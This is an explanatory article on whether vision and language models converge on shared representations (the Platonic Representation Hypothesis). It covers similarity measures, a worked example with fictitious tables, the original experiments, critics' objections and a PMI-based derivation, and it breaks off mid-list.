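# Do Vision and Language Models Converge? The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and Its Critics

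## How two models' representations are compared

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and does all its further work on such lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow, those trained separately on images and on text come to arrange these lists in the same way. If they are right, could a person use a question in words to retrieve a fact that a system has encountered only in pictures?

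Whether models organize images and text alike matters to developers who try to keep a dangerous subject out of a model by removing it from the training text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering. In their own experiments, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and cut medical terms out of the training text. Their largest filtered model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. But if a model also trains on images, which a text filter doesn't cover, and organizes images and text alike, it might learn some of the removed material from pictures of the subject.

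Whether this can happen depends in part on what "organized alike" means. In practice, researchers measure it by running two models on the same material and computing a score. There are several such scores, and they can give conflicting results.

### Layers, representations and kinds of model

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a vector (a list of numbers), transforms it and passes the result to the next. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes the network as a composition of functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. An input's representation, or embedding, at layer $l$ is the vector that comes out of the first $l$ functions. The individual numbers in this vector are the layer's neurons, and their count is the layer's width.

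So a model has as many representations of one photograph as it has layers, and nobody knows in advance which layer of an image model to set against which layer of a language model. Huh and colleagues computed their score for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest. (Taking the best of many tries raises a score by luck alone, which became one of the grounds for criticism.)

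They also had to reduce each layer's output to one vector per input. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so they averaged over the tokens of a caption. Using only the last token gave no strong signal. For the image models they used the "class token", an extra slot whose vector summarizes the whole picture. They then capped unusually large entries, because a few coordinates in these networks take extreme values, and scaled every vector to length one.

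Researchers call a kind of data a modality, and the models in this debate differ in the modalities they train on:

- Image-only models. DINOv2, from Meta, learns from photographs without captions or labels. Other image models learn to fill in masked parts of a picture, or to sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. The sorting task does bring in a little language, since people chose and named the categories.
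- Text-only language models, such as LLaMA, OpenLLaMA and BLOOM, which learn to predict the next token of a text.
- CLIP, from OpenAI, which consists of an image network and a text network that train together on pictures with their captions, so that a picture and its own caption end up close.
- Vision-language models (VLMs), which accept both images and text. LLaVA is a typical design: the vectors of an existing vision model pass through a small two-layer network into an existing language model.

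The relevant test of convergence compares a model trained only on images with one trained only on text. CLIP's image network learned from captions as well as images, so its agreement with a language model could come from the captions.

### Why the raw numbers do not match

Two models' representations of the same thing usually can't be compared by subtracting one vector from the other, because the vectors have different lengths. For example, most of the experiments in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) use the base version of DINOv2, which produces 768 numbers per image, and a version of OpenLLaMA that produces 3,200 per token.

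Even when two models' vectors have the same length, there is no reason to expect the fifth number in one to correspond to the fifth number in the other, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons and reordering the next layer's connections to match doesn't change what the network computes.

Rotation causes the same problem in a more general form. In a toy example with two neurons per model, model A represents a dog as (1, 0) and a cat as (0.8, 0.6), while model B represents the dog as (0, 1) and the cat as (−0.6, 0.8). No coordinate matches, but B is A rotated by ninety degrees, so the angle and distance between the dog and the cat are the same in both models. A comparison of how the models relate dogs to cats should therefore treat them as identical.

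Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a good similarity score should be unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling (multiplying every number by the same constant). Part of their reason is that if the starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, applying a fixed rotation to a layer does not change the distribution of possible training runs.

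A similarity score could go further and disregard every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions and squash others. The next layer could undo those too, and earlier work had argued for this. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such score gives the same value to every representation at least as wide as the number of examples, provided the examples are linearly independent. The standard cross-modal test uses 1,024 examples and many language models are wider than that, so the score could not distinguish between them. Disregarding stretching also discards information that seems real, since separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions carry the most variation.

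### Kernels from paired images and captions

Two models' representations can be compared through the similarities between inputs within each model. Researchers take a fixed set of $n$ inputs and, for each model, compute how similar every input's vector is to every other's. The results form an $n \times n$ table, which Huh and colleagues call the model's kernel. Its size depends on the number of inputs and not on the width of the model, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change its entries.

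Within one modality the two models can take the same inputs. An image model and a language model cannot, so a paired dataset has to bridge them. Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with their captions, $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The image model fills one table from the pictures and the language model fills another from the captions:

$$K_{\text{img}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{img}}(x_i), f_{\text{img}}(x_j)\rangle \qquad K_{\text{text}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{text}}(y_i), f_{\text{text}}(y_j)\rangle$$

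The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. For vectors of length one, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Row 7 of the first table holds the similarity of picture 7 to every other picture, and row 7 of the second holds the similarity of caption 7 to every other caption. The tables can be compared because they have the same shape and their rows refer to the same things. In this literature, "alignment" means how similar two such tables are, not the alignment of AI systems with human aims. The method assumes that pictures and captions match one to one, which critics have since disputed.

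### Three scores

Mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap, or mutual kNN, is the score behind the main cross-modal result of Huh and colleagues. For each item $i$, find the $k$ items most similar to it according to the image model and call that set $N_{\text{img}}(i)$. Do the same with the language model. Count the items in both sets, divide by $k$, and average over all items:

$$\text{mKNN}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{img}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

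A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbors in both models, and 0 means no item has any neighbors in common. The score discards rotation, scale, the distances to the neighbors, everything outside the top $k$, and the order within the top $k$, so the neighbor lists {a, b, c} and {c, a, b} count as a perfect match.

Two unrelated models would still share some neighbors by chance. If the gallery, the set of items searched for neighbors, contains $n$ items, each item has $n-1$ possible neighbors. If the second model picked its $k$ neighbors at random, each would be in the first model's set with probability $k/(n-1)$. The expected score is therefore also $k/(n-1)$, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With the usual settings, $k = 10$ and $n = 1024$, chance is 10/1023, or about 0.0098. A score of 0.10 means the models share one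 neighbor in ten on average, which is low on a scale from 0 to 1 but about ten times chance. The chance level falls as the gallery grows.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, uses the whole table. First center each kernel: from every entry subtract its row average and its column average, then add back the average of the whole table. Write $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the centered kernels of the two models. Then

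$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly scaling a model's representations does not change it, but it depends on the actual sizes of the similarities, for distant pairs as much as for close ones.

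CKA can also be written in terms of the representations. If $X$ and $Y$ are matrices containing the two models' centered vectors, one row per item, then CKA is $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$ divided by $\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator sums the squared covariances between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. Because of the squares, the few directions along which the data vary most dominate the result, and fine distinctions that account for little variance barely affect it. Unrelated representations also score above zero on finite samples, especially when the models are wide, and Gröger and colleagues base their criticism on this.

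Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It computes the distances between all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of items in each model, ranks each model's distances, and correlates the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). It therefore keeps the order of the distances but not their sizes. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change the result if the distance is cosine or Euclidean. The original version compared vectors by Pearson correlation, which makes the result sensitive to rotation because it subtracts each vector's own mean first, as Klabunde and colleagues point out.

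### A worked example

Take six items, each with a photograph and a caption: a dog, a cat, a duck, a boat, a car and a bus. The numbers below are fictitious, but both tables are possible kernels of vectors of length one. The image model gives these similarities:

| Image | dog | cat | duck | boat | car | bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
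| cat | 0.80 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| duck | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| boat | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| car | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| bus | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 |

The language model, working from the captions, gives these:

| Text | dog | cat | duck | boat | car | bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
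| cat | 0.70 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| duck | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| boat | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| car | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |
| bus | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1 |

The main difference is the duck. Its photograph is mostly water, like the boat's, so the image model puts the two close together. The language model puts the duck with the other animals. For mutual kNN with $k = 2$, read off the two largest entries in each row, leaving out the diagonal:

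| Item | Neighbors in images | Neighbors in text | Share in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | cat, duck | cat, duck | 2/2 |
| cat | dog, duck | dog, duck | 2/2 |
| duck | boat, dog | dog, cat | 1/2 |
| boat | duck, bus | bus, car | 1/2 |
| car | bus, boat | bus, boat | 2/2 |
| bus | car, boat | car, boat | 2/2 |

The average is 5/6, or 0.833. Random neighbors would score $k/(n-1) = 2/5$ on average, so this is only about twice chance. The chance score is high because the gallery is small.

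RSA ranks the fifteen pairs in each table by similarity. Using distances instead would reverse both rankings and leave their correlation unchanged. Duck and boat are the third closest pair in the image table and the seventh in the text table, a difference of 4. The squared differences over all fifteen pairs add up to 36, so Spearman's formula gives $1 - 6\cdot 36/(15\cdot 224) = 0.936$. For CKA, the products of matching entries in the two centered tables add up to 4.06, and the squared entries add up to 4.43 in one table and 4.19 in the other, so the score is $4.06/\sqrt{4.43 \cdot 4.19} = 0.942$.

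Now suppose the similarity of dog and cat in the image table rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and every other entry stays the same. Dog and cat were already the closest pair, so no item gets a new neighbor and no pair changes rank. Mutual kNN and RSA therefore stay the same, and only CKA changes.

If we instead raise the similarity between cat and boat in the original table from 0.05 to 0.22, mutual kNN again doesn't change, because neither is among the other's two nearest neighbors still. But RSA drops, because the pair has moved past six other pairs in the ranking.

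A third change, smaller than either of the others, lowers the similarity between car and boat from 0.25 to 0.19. The dog, at 0.20, replaces the boat as the car's second-nearest neighbor. This time mutual kNN falls by a tenth of its value, while the other two scores hardly move.

| Change to the image table | Mutual kNN ($k=2$) | RSA | Linear CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.833 | 0.936 | 0.942 |
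| dog–cat, 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.833 | 0.936 | 0.935 |
| cat–boat, 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.833 | 0.868 | 0.936 |
| car–boat, 0.25 to 0.19 | 0.750 | 0.929 | 0.938 |

Huh and colleagues used tables with 1,024 rows, and mutual kNN with $k=10$ uses ten entries from each row, about 1 percent of the table. The other 99 percent could be arranged quite differently in the two models without affecting the score, as long as no entry moved into a row's top ten.

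Huh and colleagues chose the measure with this in mind. Their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, and they argue that CKA is too strict for the purpose because it may not matter exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in a model's representation. That seems reasonable if the aim is to test whether two models group the same things together. It is harder to accept if the claim is that both are approaching a shared model of reality, since such a model would presumably include the relations between unlike things.

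## The case for convergence: what Huh and colleagues found

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that neural networks, whatever their training goal or type of data, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". On this view, image models and text models grow more alike as they improve, and both come to represent the structure of the world that produced the photographs and the text.

The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only through the shadows it casts on a wall. In the hypothesis, the shadows are the training data. Huh and colleagues use "statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of how likely events in the world are to occur, separately and together. They claim that models are converging and conjecture that the trend ends in a shared representation of this kind, but they do not claim that existing models already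 share one.

The work began in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Researchers knew that training larger networks on more data improved them at many tasks, but not why. Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Phillip Isola's laboratory at MIT, began meeting with Isola, Brian Cheung and Tongzhou Wang to discuss what scaling does to a network's representations. A year later they wrote a position paper, the kind that argues for a view, and presented it in a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. Much of the paper surveys other people's results, the oldest of which come from computer vision.

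### Vision networks with interchangeable parts

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the front of one image classifier to the back of another. The back always came from AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Its first five layers are convolutional, meaning that they search for small patterns across the image. The front came from another network trained on ImageNet, Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), or both.

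Joined directly, the hybrids got more than 99 percent of images wrong, as one would expect when the order of neurons is arbitrary. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore trained one linear layer at the join to translate between the two halves. Researchers now call this "model stitching". The unmodified AlexNet got 43 percent of images wrong, and the stitched networks did as follows:

| Layers taken from the other network | Other network trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places | Trained on both |
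| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first only | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| first two | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| first three | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| first four | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| all five | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Huh and colleagues cite this as a case where a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on Places fit together and still perform well. That holds when the first two layers come from the Places network, but when all five do, the hybrid makes 50% more errors than the original. Early layers mostly detect edges and simple textures, which any network that handles photographs needs to do. A language model has no use for edge detectors, so whatever vision and language models share must lie in deeper layers. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) find the alignment mainly in the later layers.

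Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to choose between two extreme views of training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that differ in starting weights, architecture or objective learn incompatible internal representations, even if they perform equally well. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named for Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. In that case, plugging the early layers of one good network into another should reduce performance only slightly, and plugging a better network's layers into a worse one should improve the worse one.

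Their results mostly favored the Anna Karenina scenario. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs, and joined them at each layer in turn. The error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. It rose by at most about 5 points when they joined networks that had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels to one that had learned with labels. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. As a control, they stitched in an untrained network, which performed badly, so the joining layer alone could not explain the good results. But every network handled images, and each pair shared an architecture, apart from differences in width.

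Huh and colleagues' hypothesis assumes that the Anna Karenina scenario holds, and adds that the representation the "happy" networks share reflects the statistics of the real world. Agreement among networks is direct evidence only for the Anna Karenina part. Networks trained on the same pictures might agree because they have all picked up the same quirks of that collection. Quanta Magazine gives this as the reason for comparing networks across kinds of data. If a network trained on photographs and one trained on text still agree, a quirk of one dataset can't explain it. But people might still photograph and write about the same things, in which case the models would be converging on what people choose to record.

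Huh and colleagues also cite other kinds of evidence. Moschella and colleagues (2022) connected an encoder for one language to a decoder for another without training a layer to join them, by describing each item through its similarities to other items. Dravid and colleagues (2023) found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same pattern in many different vision models. Other studies have found similarities between representations in neural networks and in brains.

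### Seventy-eight vision models

In their own first test, Huh and colleagues asked whether more capable vision models are also more alike. They measured the competence of 78 vision models on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 image classification tasks. For each task, they froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on its representations, using at most 10,000 images. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 percent of the best result among the 78.

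They then compared the models with one another using mutual kNN ($k = 10$) on 1,000 images from Places-365. All the models took the same images, so the test needed no captions. Finally, they grouped the models by how many VTAB tasks each solved and averaged the scores within each group.

Models that solved many tasks had representations much more similar to each other than models that solved few. Huh and colleagues adapt Tolstoy again to summarize this: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." On a map that places similar models close together, the strong models form a tight cluster.

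The makeup of the 78 models complicates this. Seventeen are vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models and range in size from tiny to giant. One is an untrained network. The other 60 are ResNets, a type of convolutional network, trained by contrastive learning. This method teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. Most of the 60 learned from unusual datasets, many made up of synthetic images.

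The transformers probably make up most of the strong group. If so, the strong models share an architecture and probably similar training photographs, while the weak group would contain many networks that each learned from a different kind of artificial picture. Competence, architecture and training data vary together in this experiment, so it can't show which of them makes the strong models alike.

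### Photographs against captions

The experiment on images and text is the one that made the hypothesis famous. Huh and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They took 1,024 pictures with their captions from WIT, a dataset built from Wikipedia.
2. They ran the pictures through vision transformers of several sizes with five kinds of training: sorting ImageNet pictures into categories, filling in masked parts of pictures, DINOv2, CLIP, and CLIP with further training on ImageNet categories.
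3. They ran the captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, eleven models by Quanta Magazine's count.
4. For each vision model and language model, they took the best mutual kNN score ($k = 10$) over all pairs of layers. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 scores to choose from.
5. They plotted that highest score against the language model's skill at predicting text.

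They measured this skill on four million tokens of web text as 1 minus bits per byte. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a text that takes up $B$ bytes, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_t \log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Suppose the next token is " boat", which takes up five bytes including the space, and the model gave it a probability of 1/8. The loss on this token is 3 bits, or 0.6 bits per byte, and the skill score is 0.4. A better model gives the right token a higher probability and so has a lower loss. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes the models comparable, since each model family splits text into tokens differently.

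The alignment score rose roughly linearly with language skill. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. CLIP scored higher than models trained on images alone, as expected, because its image network learned from captions. Further training on ImageNet categories lowered CLIP's score. This fits Huh and colleagues' view that pressure to handle many tasks drives convergence, since the further training narrows the model to a single task.

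The highest score Huh and colleagues discuss is 0.16, meaning that the two models share, on average, 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbors. They ask whether this shows strong alignment with some noise left over, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain, and leave the question open. The score is about sixteen times the 0.0098 expected by chance, but about a third of the roughly 0.5 that Herbst and colleagues find for pairs of vision models and for pairs of language models.

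The slope matters more to the hypothesis than the level. But a straight line on this plot can't rise forever, because the skill score can't reach 1. That would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty. The alignment at which the line would stop depends on its slope, and nothing in the data suggests that it would be near 1.

These are scores from 2024, for language models that are now several generations old, and later work has re-run the test with newer ones.

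### Why not CKA

The upward trend in alignment depends on the choice of score. Huh and colleagues first used CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. Changing the measure after seeing a result is a reason for caution, though they give more than one argument for the change.

One argument comes from Bansal and colleagues, who had found that CKA can miss similarities that stitching reveals. When they compared a network trained without labels to one trained with them on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, yet stitching never raised the error by more than 3 points. They use a thought experiment to explain how this can happen. If someone adds 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation, CKA falls because it counts every coordinate, but the useful information is still there and a joining layer can ignore the noise.

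Huh and colleagues also show how the two scores are related. They defined an intermediate score, CKNNA, which works like CKA but keeps the product of two matching entries, for items $i$ and $j$, only when $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbors of $i$ in both models:

$$A_k(K,L) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij} \qquad \text{CKNNA}_k = \frac{A_k(K,L)}{\sqrt{A_k(K,K)\,A_k(L,L)}}$$

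Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 for the pairs included in the sum and 0 for all others. When $k$ covers the whole table, every pair is included and the result is CKA. If we keep $k$ small and replace each product in $A_k(K,L)$ by 1, the sum is the number of shared neighbors, which is mutual kNN multiplied by $nk$. So mutual kNN is a version of CKA that ignores distant pairs and treats all near pairs as equally near.

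They then varied $k$. The trend was inconclusive at large values and became clearer and more consistent across vision models as $k$ shrank. They had divided each curve by the spread of its own scores, so the comparison shows how steady the rise is, not how large. The regular change with $k$ makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky choice of measure. But it also limits the claim, because the evidence for convergence between images and text is about near neighbors.

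The choice of score mattered less among the 78 vision models, where most of the scores that Huh and colleagues tried correlated highly with each other. For comparisons between images and text, they report that the outcome depended on both the score and what the vision model had been trained to do.

Gröger and colleagues later corrected both kinds of score for chance and found that the mutual kNN trend remained but the CKA trend largely flattened.

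### Alignment and test results

Huh and colleagues reason that if models are converging on a more accurate representation of reality, the better-aligned ones should also do better at practical tasks. They compared language models' alignment to DINOv2 with their results on two tests, adding newer families for this comparison, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a short description. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems.

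HellaSwag scores rose linearly with alignment. GSM8K scores followed what Huh and colleagues call an "emergence"-like pattern. Emergence means that an ability is nearly absent in weaker models and then appears rather suddenly in stronger ones.

I would not put much weight on this plot. Larger language models are better at almost everything, including predicting text, and the main experiment had already found that models better at predicting text tend to be better aligned. Alignment would therefore correlate with test results even if it contributed nothing to them. To show more, one would have to compare models that predict text equally well and check whether the better-aligned ones score higher on the tests. The link to mathematics also looks fragile. When Herbst and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and more detailed captions, alignment correlated strongly with results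 on a science quiz but not significantly with GSM8K.

### Doubts and reception

Huh and colleagues name several limits to their claim. Images and text don't carry all the same information, which may limit how much the models can agree. They see less convergence in robotics, which doesn't yet have a standard way to represent the state of the world. A system built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structures, may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality.

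They also concede that some of the convergence may come from researchers' choices. Developers often aim for humanlike reasoning and favor designs that run well on the available hardware. This seems to me the most serious alternative explanation, because every vision and language model in the image-text experiment was a transformer.

Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the community calls the hypothesis obvious and the other half "obviously wrong", and that the team was happy with that response. Koepke and colleagues note that later papers tend to cite it in its broad form, without the conditions of the original experiment. Some supporters of training on language alone have also taken it as encouragement, reasoning that if every modality leads to the same representation, one might as well use text, the most convenient.

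In interviews with Quanta Magazine, critics raised different objections. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models at the University of Chicago, points out that a test on a single dataset may not generalize, and that a more unusual dataset might produce a different result. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia doubts that any simple theory will explain systems with a trillion parameters.

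Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, advised three of the four authors and thinks they are wrong. In his view, the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, but most of what we encounter in the world has features that are hard to translate. As an example, he says that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalog.

Isola replies that science looks for universals, so he finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not. That is a sensible way to choose what to study, but a weaker way to test a hypothesis about where all capable models are heading, because only cases of disagreement could refute it.

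Efros later looked for such cases. He, Koepke and two colleagues repeated the original test on 55 language models and found that recent ones mostly fall off the 2024 trend line when performance is measured by a test of reasoning or knowledge. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that the trend does continue for newer ones, provided the captions are clean and informative enough.

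## Why models might converge, and on what

Whether the 2024 trend continues depends on what causes it. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could push networks toward the same representation, and they argue mathematically for what that representation would be.

### Three pressures

Every task a network has to perform rules out some ways of representing its inputs. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks that must do more have less room to differ. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They count general-purpose training as many tasks at once, since predicting the next word of any text requires getting many different things right.

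This is a good reason to expect two capable image models to agree, but a weaker reason to expect an image model to agree with a language model, because the set of workable representations could shrink for each of them without the two sets becoming more similar.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested how task overlap affects representational similarity within one modality. They made images that each showed a shape and a digit in some color, then trained pairs of classifiers on the same images, varying how much their tasks overlapped. In the pair with the least overlap, one network sorted the images by shape (8 classes) and the other by digit (10 classes). In the pair with the most, both sorted by shape, digit and color together (800 classes). Across nearly all their experiments, networks whose tasks overlapped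 more had more similar representations. But the tasks also became harder as they overlapped more, so this design can't separate the effect of overlap from the effect of difficulty.

The capacity hypothesis holds that larger networks are more likely to converge because they can reach the best representation for their training objective, if one exists. Smaller networks may be unable to express it and end up with approximations that differ from network to network. Huh and colleagues extend this to networks with different objectives, provided those objectives have similar optima. It is disputed whether filling in masked patches of a photograph and predicting the next word have similar optima. Gröger and colleagues show that greater width and depth can raise similarity scores by themselves, which also makes the hypothesis hard to test.

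A larger network also has more ways to fit the same data, so two large networks might learn different representations. Huh and colleagues respond with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which is that networks favor simple fits and larger networks favor them more strongly. Some of this bias comes from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, and some appears without them. For this bias to make image and text models converge, the simplest way to model a billion photographs would have to resemble the simplest way to model a billion sentences.

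So all three pressures could make image models converge with one another, and language models with one another, without the two groups converging on the same representation. The mathematical argument is meant to show why the two groups would also converge.

### From events to a kernel

Huh and colleagues describe an idealized world whose history is a sequence of discrete events. An observation function turns each event into something a model can take in, such as a photograph or a sentence. They assume this function is one-to-one (bijective), so an event always produces the same photograph and no two events produce the same one.

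Now choose a time window and look at pairs of events that fall within it. Write $P(a,b)$ for the probability that such a pair consists of $a$ and $b$, and $P(a)$ for how often $a$ occurs overall. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two events is

$$K_{\text{PMI}}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

It is zero if the events occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

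A contrastive learner receives two observations and has to decide whether they come from nearby moments (a positive pair) or from moments picked independently (a negative pair). It bases the decision on the inner product of the two vectors it assigns. If a share $q$ of the training pairs is positive, Bayes' rule gives the correct odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{negative}\mid a,b)} = \frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)\,P(b)}$$

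Training pushes the inner product toward the logarithm of these odds, so at the optimum

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = K_{\text{PMI}}(a,b) + c, \qquad c = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The inner products make up the learner's kernel, so its kernel is the PMI table plus a constant. (Not every table can arise from inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that this one can if the world is "smooth" enough, in a sense they define.)

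The argument doesn't depend on the type of observation. Because observation is one-to-one, the photographs of $a$ and $b$ occur together exactly as often as the events do, and so do the sentences about them. A learner trained only on photographs and one trained only on sentences therefore end up with the same kernel, apart from the constant.

### Three events, and a vague caption

An example world has three events: a gull lands, a pigeon lands, and a boat passes. The table gives invented counts for 32 nearby pairs, each counted in both orders.

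| | gull | pigeon | boat | total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gull | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| pigeon | 1 | 14 | 1 | 16 |
| boat | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Gull and boat make up 3/32 of the pairs. By chance they would make up 8/32 × 8/32, or 2/32, so they occur together 1.5 times as often as expected, and their PMI is $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.585$. Pigeon and boat make up 1/32 of the pairs, compared with 4/32 by chance, so their PMI is −2. The PMI of gull and pigeon is also −2.

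If four-fifths of the training pairs are positive, the constant is $\log_2 4 = 2$. The inner product must then be 2.585 for gull and boat, and 0 for the pigeon with either of them. Three numbers per event are enough to produce these values, for example (1.671, 0.456, 0) for the gull, (1.671, −0.456, 0) for the boat and (0, 0, 1.675) for the pigeon. These vectors also give the right inner product of each event with itself. A learner trained on captions could arrive at a rotated version of the same vectors.

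Now suppose the captions use "a bird lands" for both the gull and the pigeon. The photographs are the same, but the text learner has only two sentences. "A bird lands" has a total of 24, and it occurs with the boat in 4 of the 32 pairs, where chance would give 6. The PMI is $\log_2(4/6) = -0.585$.

| Pair | Photographs | Captions, one per event | Captions with "a bird lands" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
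| gull, boat | 0.585 | 0.585 | −0.585 |
| pigeon, boat | −2 | −2 | −0.585 |
| gull, pigeon | −2 | −2 | 0.152 |

In the image kernel, the gull's nearest neighbor is the boat. In the text kernel, it's the pigeon, because the two birds have become the same point. A larger network or more data wouldn't repair this, since both learners have already reached their optimum and the optima are different. (What such many-to-one pairing does to measured scores comes up under the case that only broad categories are shared.)

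Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observation. It may be impossible to describe in words what it's like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it's hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech." For such cases, they claim only that the representation with less information will align with the richer one up to a cap set by the information the two inputs share and the capacity of each model. In the example, a photograph carries 1.5 bits about which event took place, and a caption with the vague wording carries 0.81 bits.

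They tested this with the Densely Captioned Images dataset, which pairs pictures with very long descriptions. They used a language model, Llama 3, to summarize each description at several shorter lengths, then measured alignment at each length. The average score rose as the captions got longer, as the fallback claim predicts. Later researchers extended the test to captions of hundreds of words, and the section on broad categories covers their work.

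Koepke and colleagues note that Huh and colleagues leave open whether the cap matters in practice. Huh and colleagues point out that CLIP, which is trained to capture only what pictures and captions share, still does very well on purely visual tasks. But the cap also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because anyone can attribute a low score to missing information unless an independent estimate of the shared information shows that the models should have scored higher.

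### Does the derivation describe real models?

Huh and colleagues compared how colors co-occur with how similar they look to people. From CIFAR-10, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart and computed the PMI of every two colors. They treated the colors as unrelated labels, so any resemblance between red and orange had to come from co-occurrence. For language, they put 20 color words into short sentences and measured the distances between the resulting vectors in two models, one trained to fill in masked words and one trained contrastively. They turned each set of distances into a three-dimensional layout and compared it with CIELAB, a color space designed so that equal distances look equally different to people. All the layouts were roughly the same.

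Color is a favorable case for convergence. Neighboring pixels often belong to one smoothly shaded surface, so similar colors are bound to occur together. The comparison also relies on the positions of just 20 words in a plot. Still, the statistics of pictures and of text do lead to similar arrangements of colors, and both agree with human perception.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give four reasons to doubt that PMI explains the agreement among real models:

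- The PMI table may differ between datasets and between modalities.
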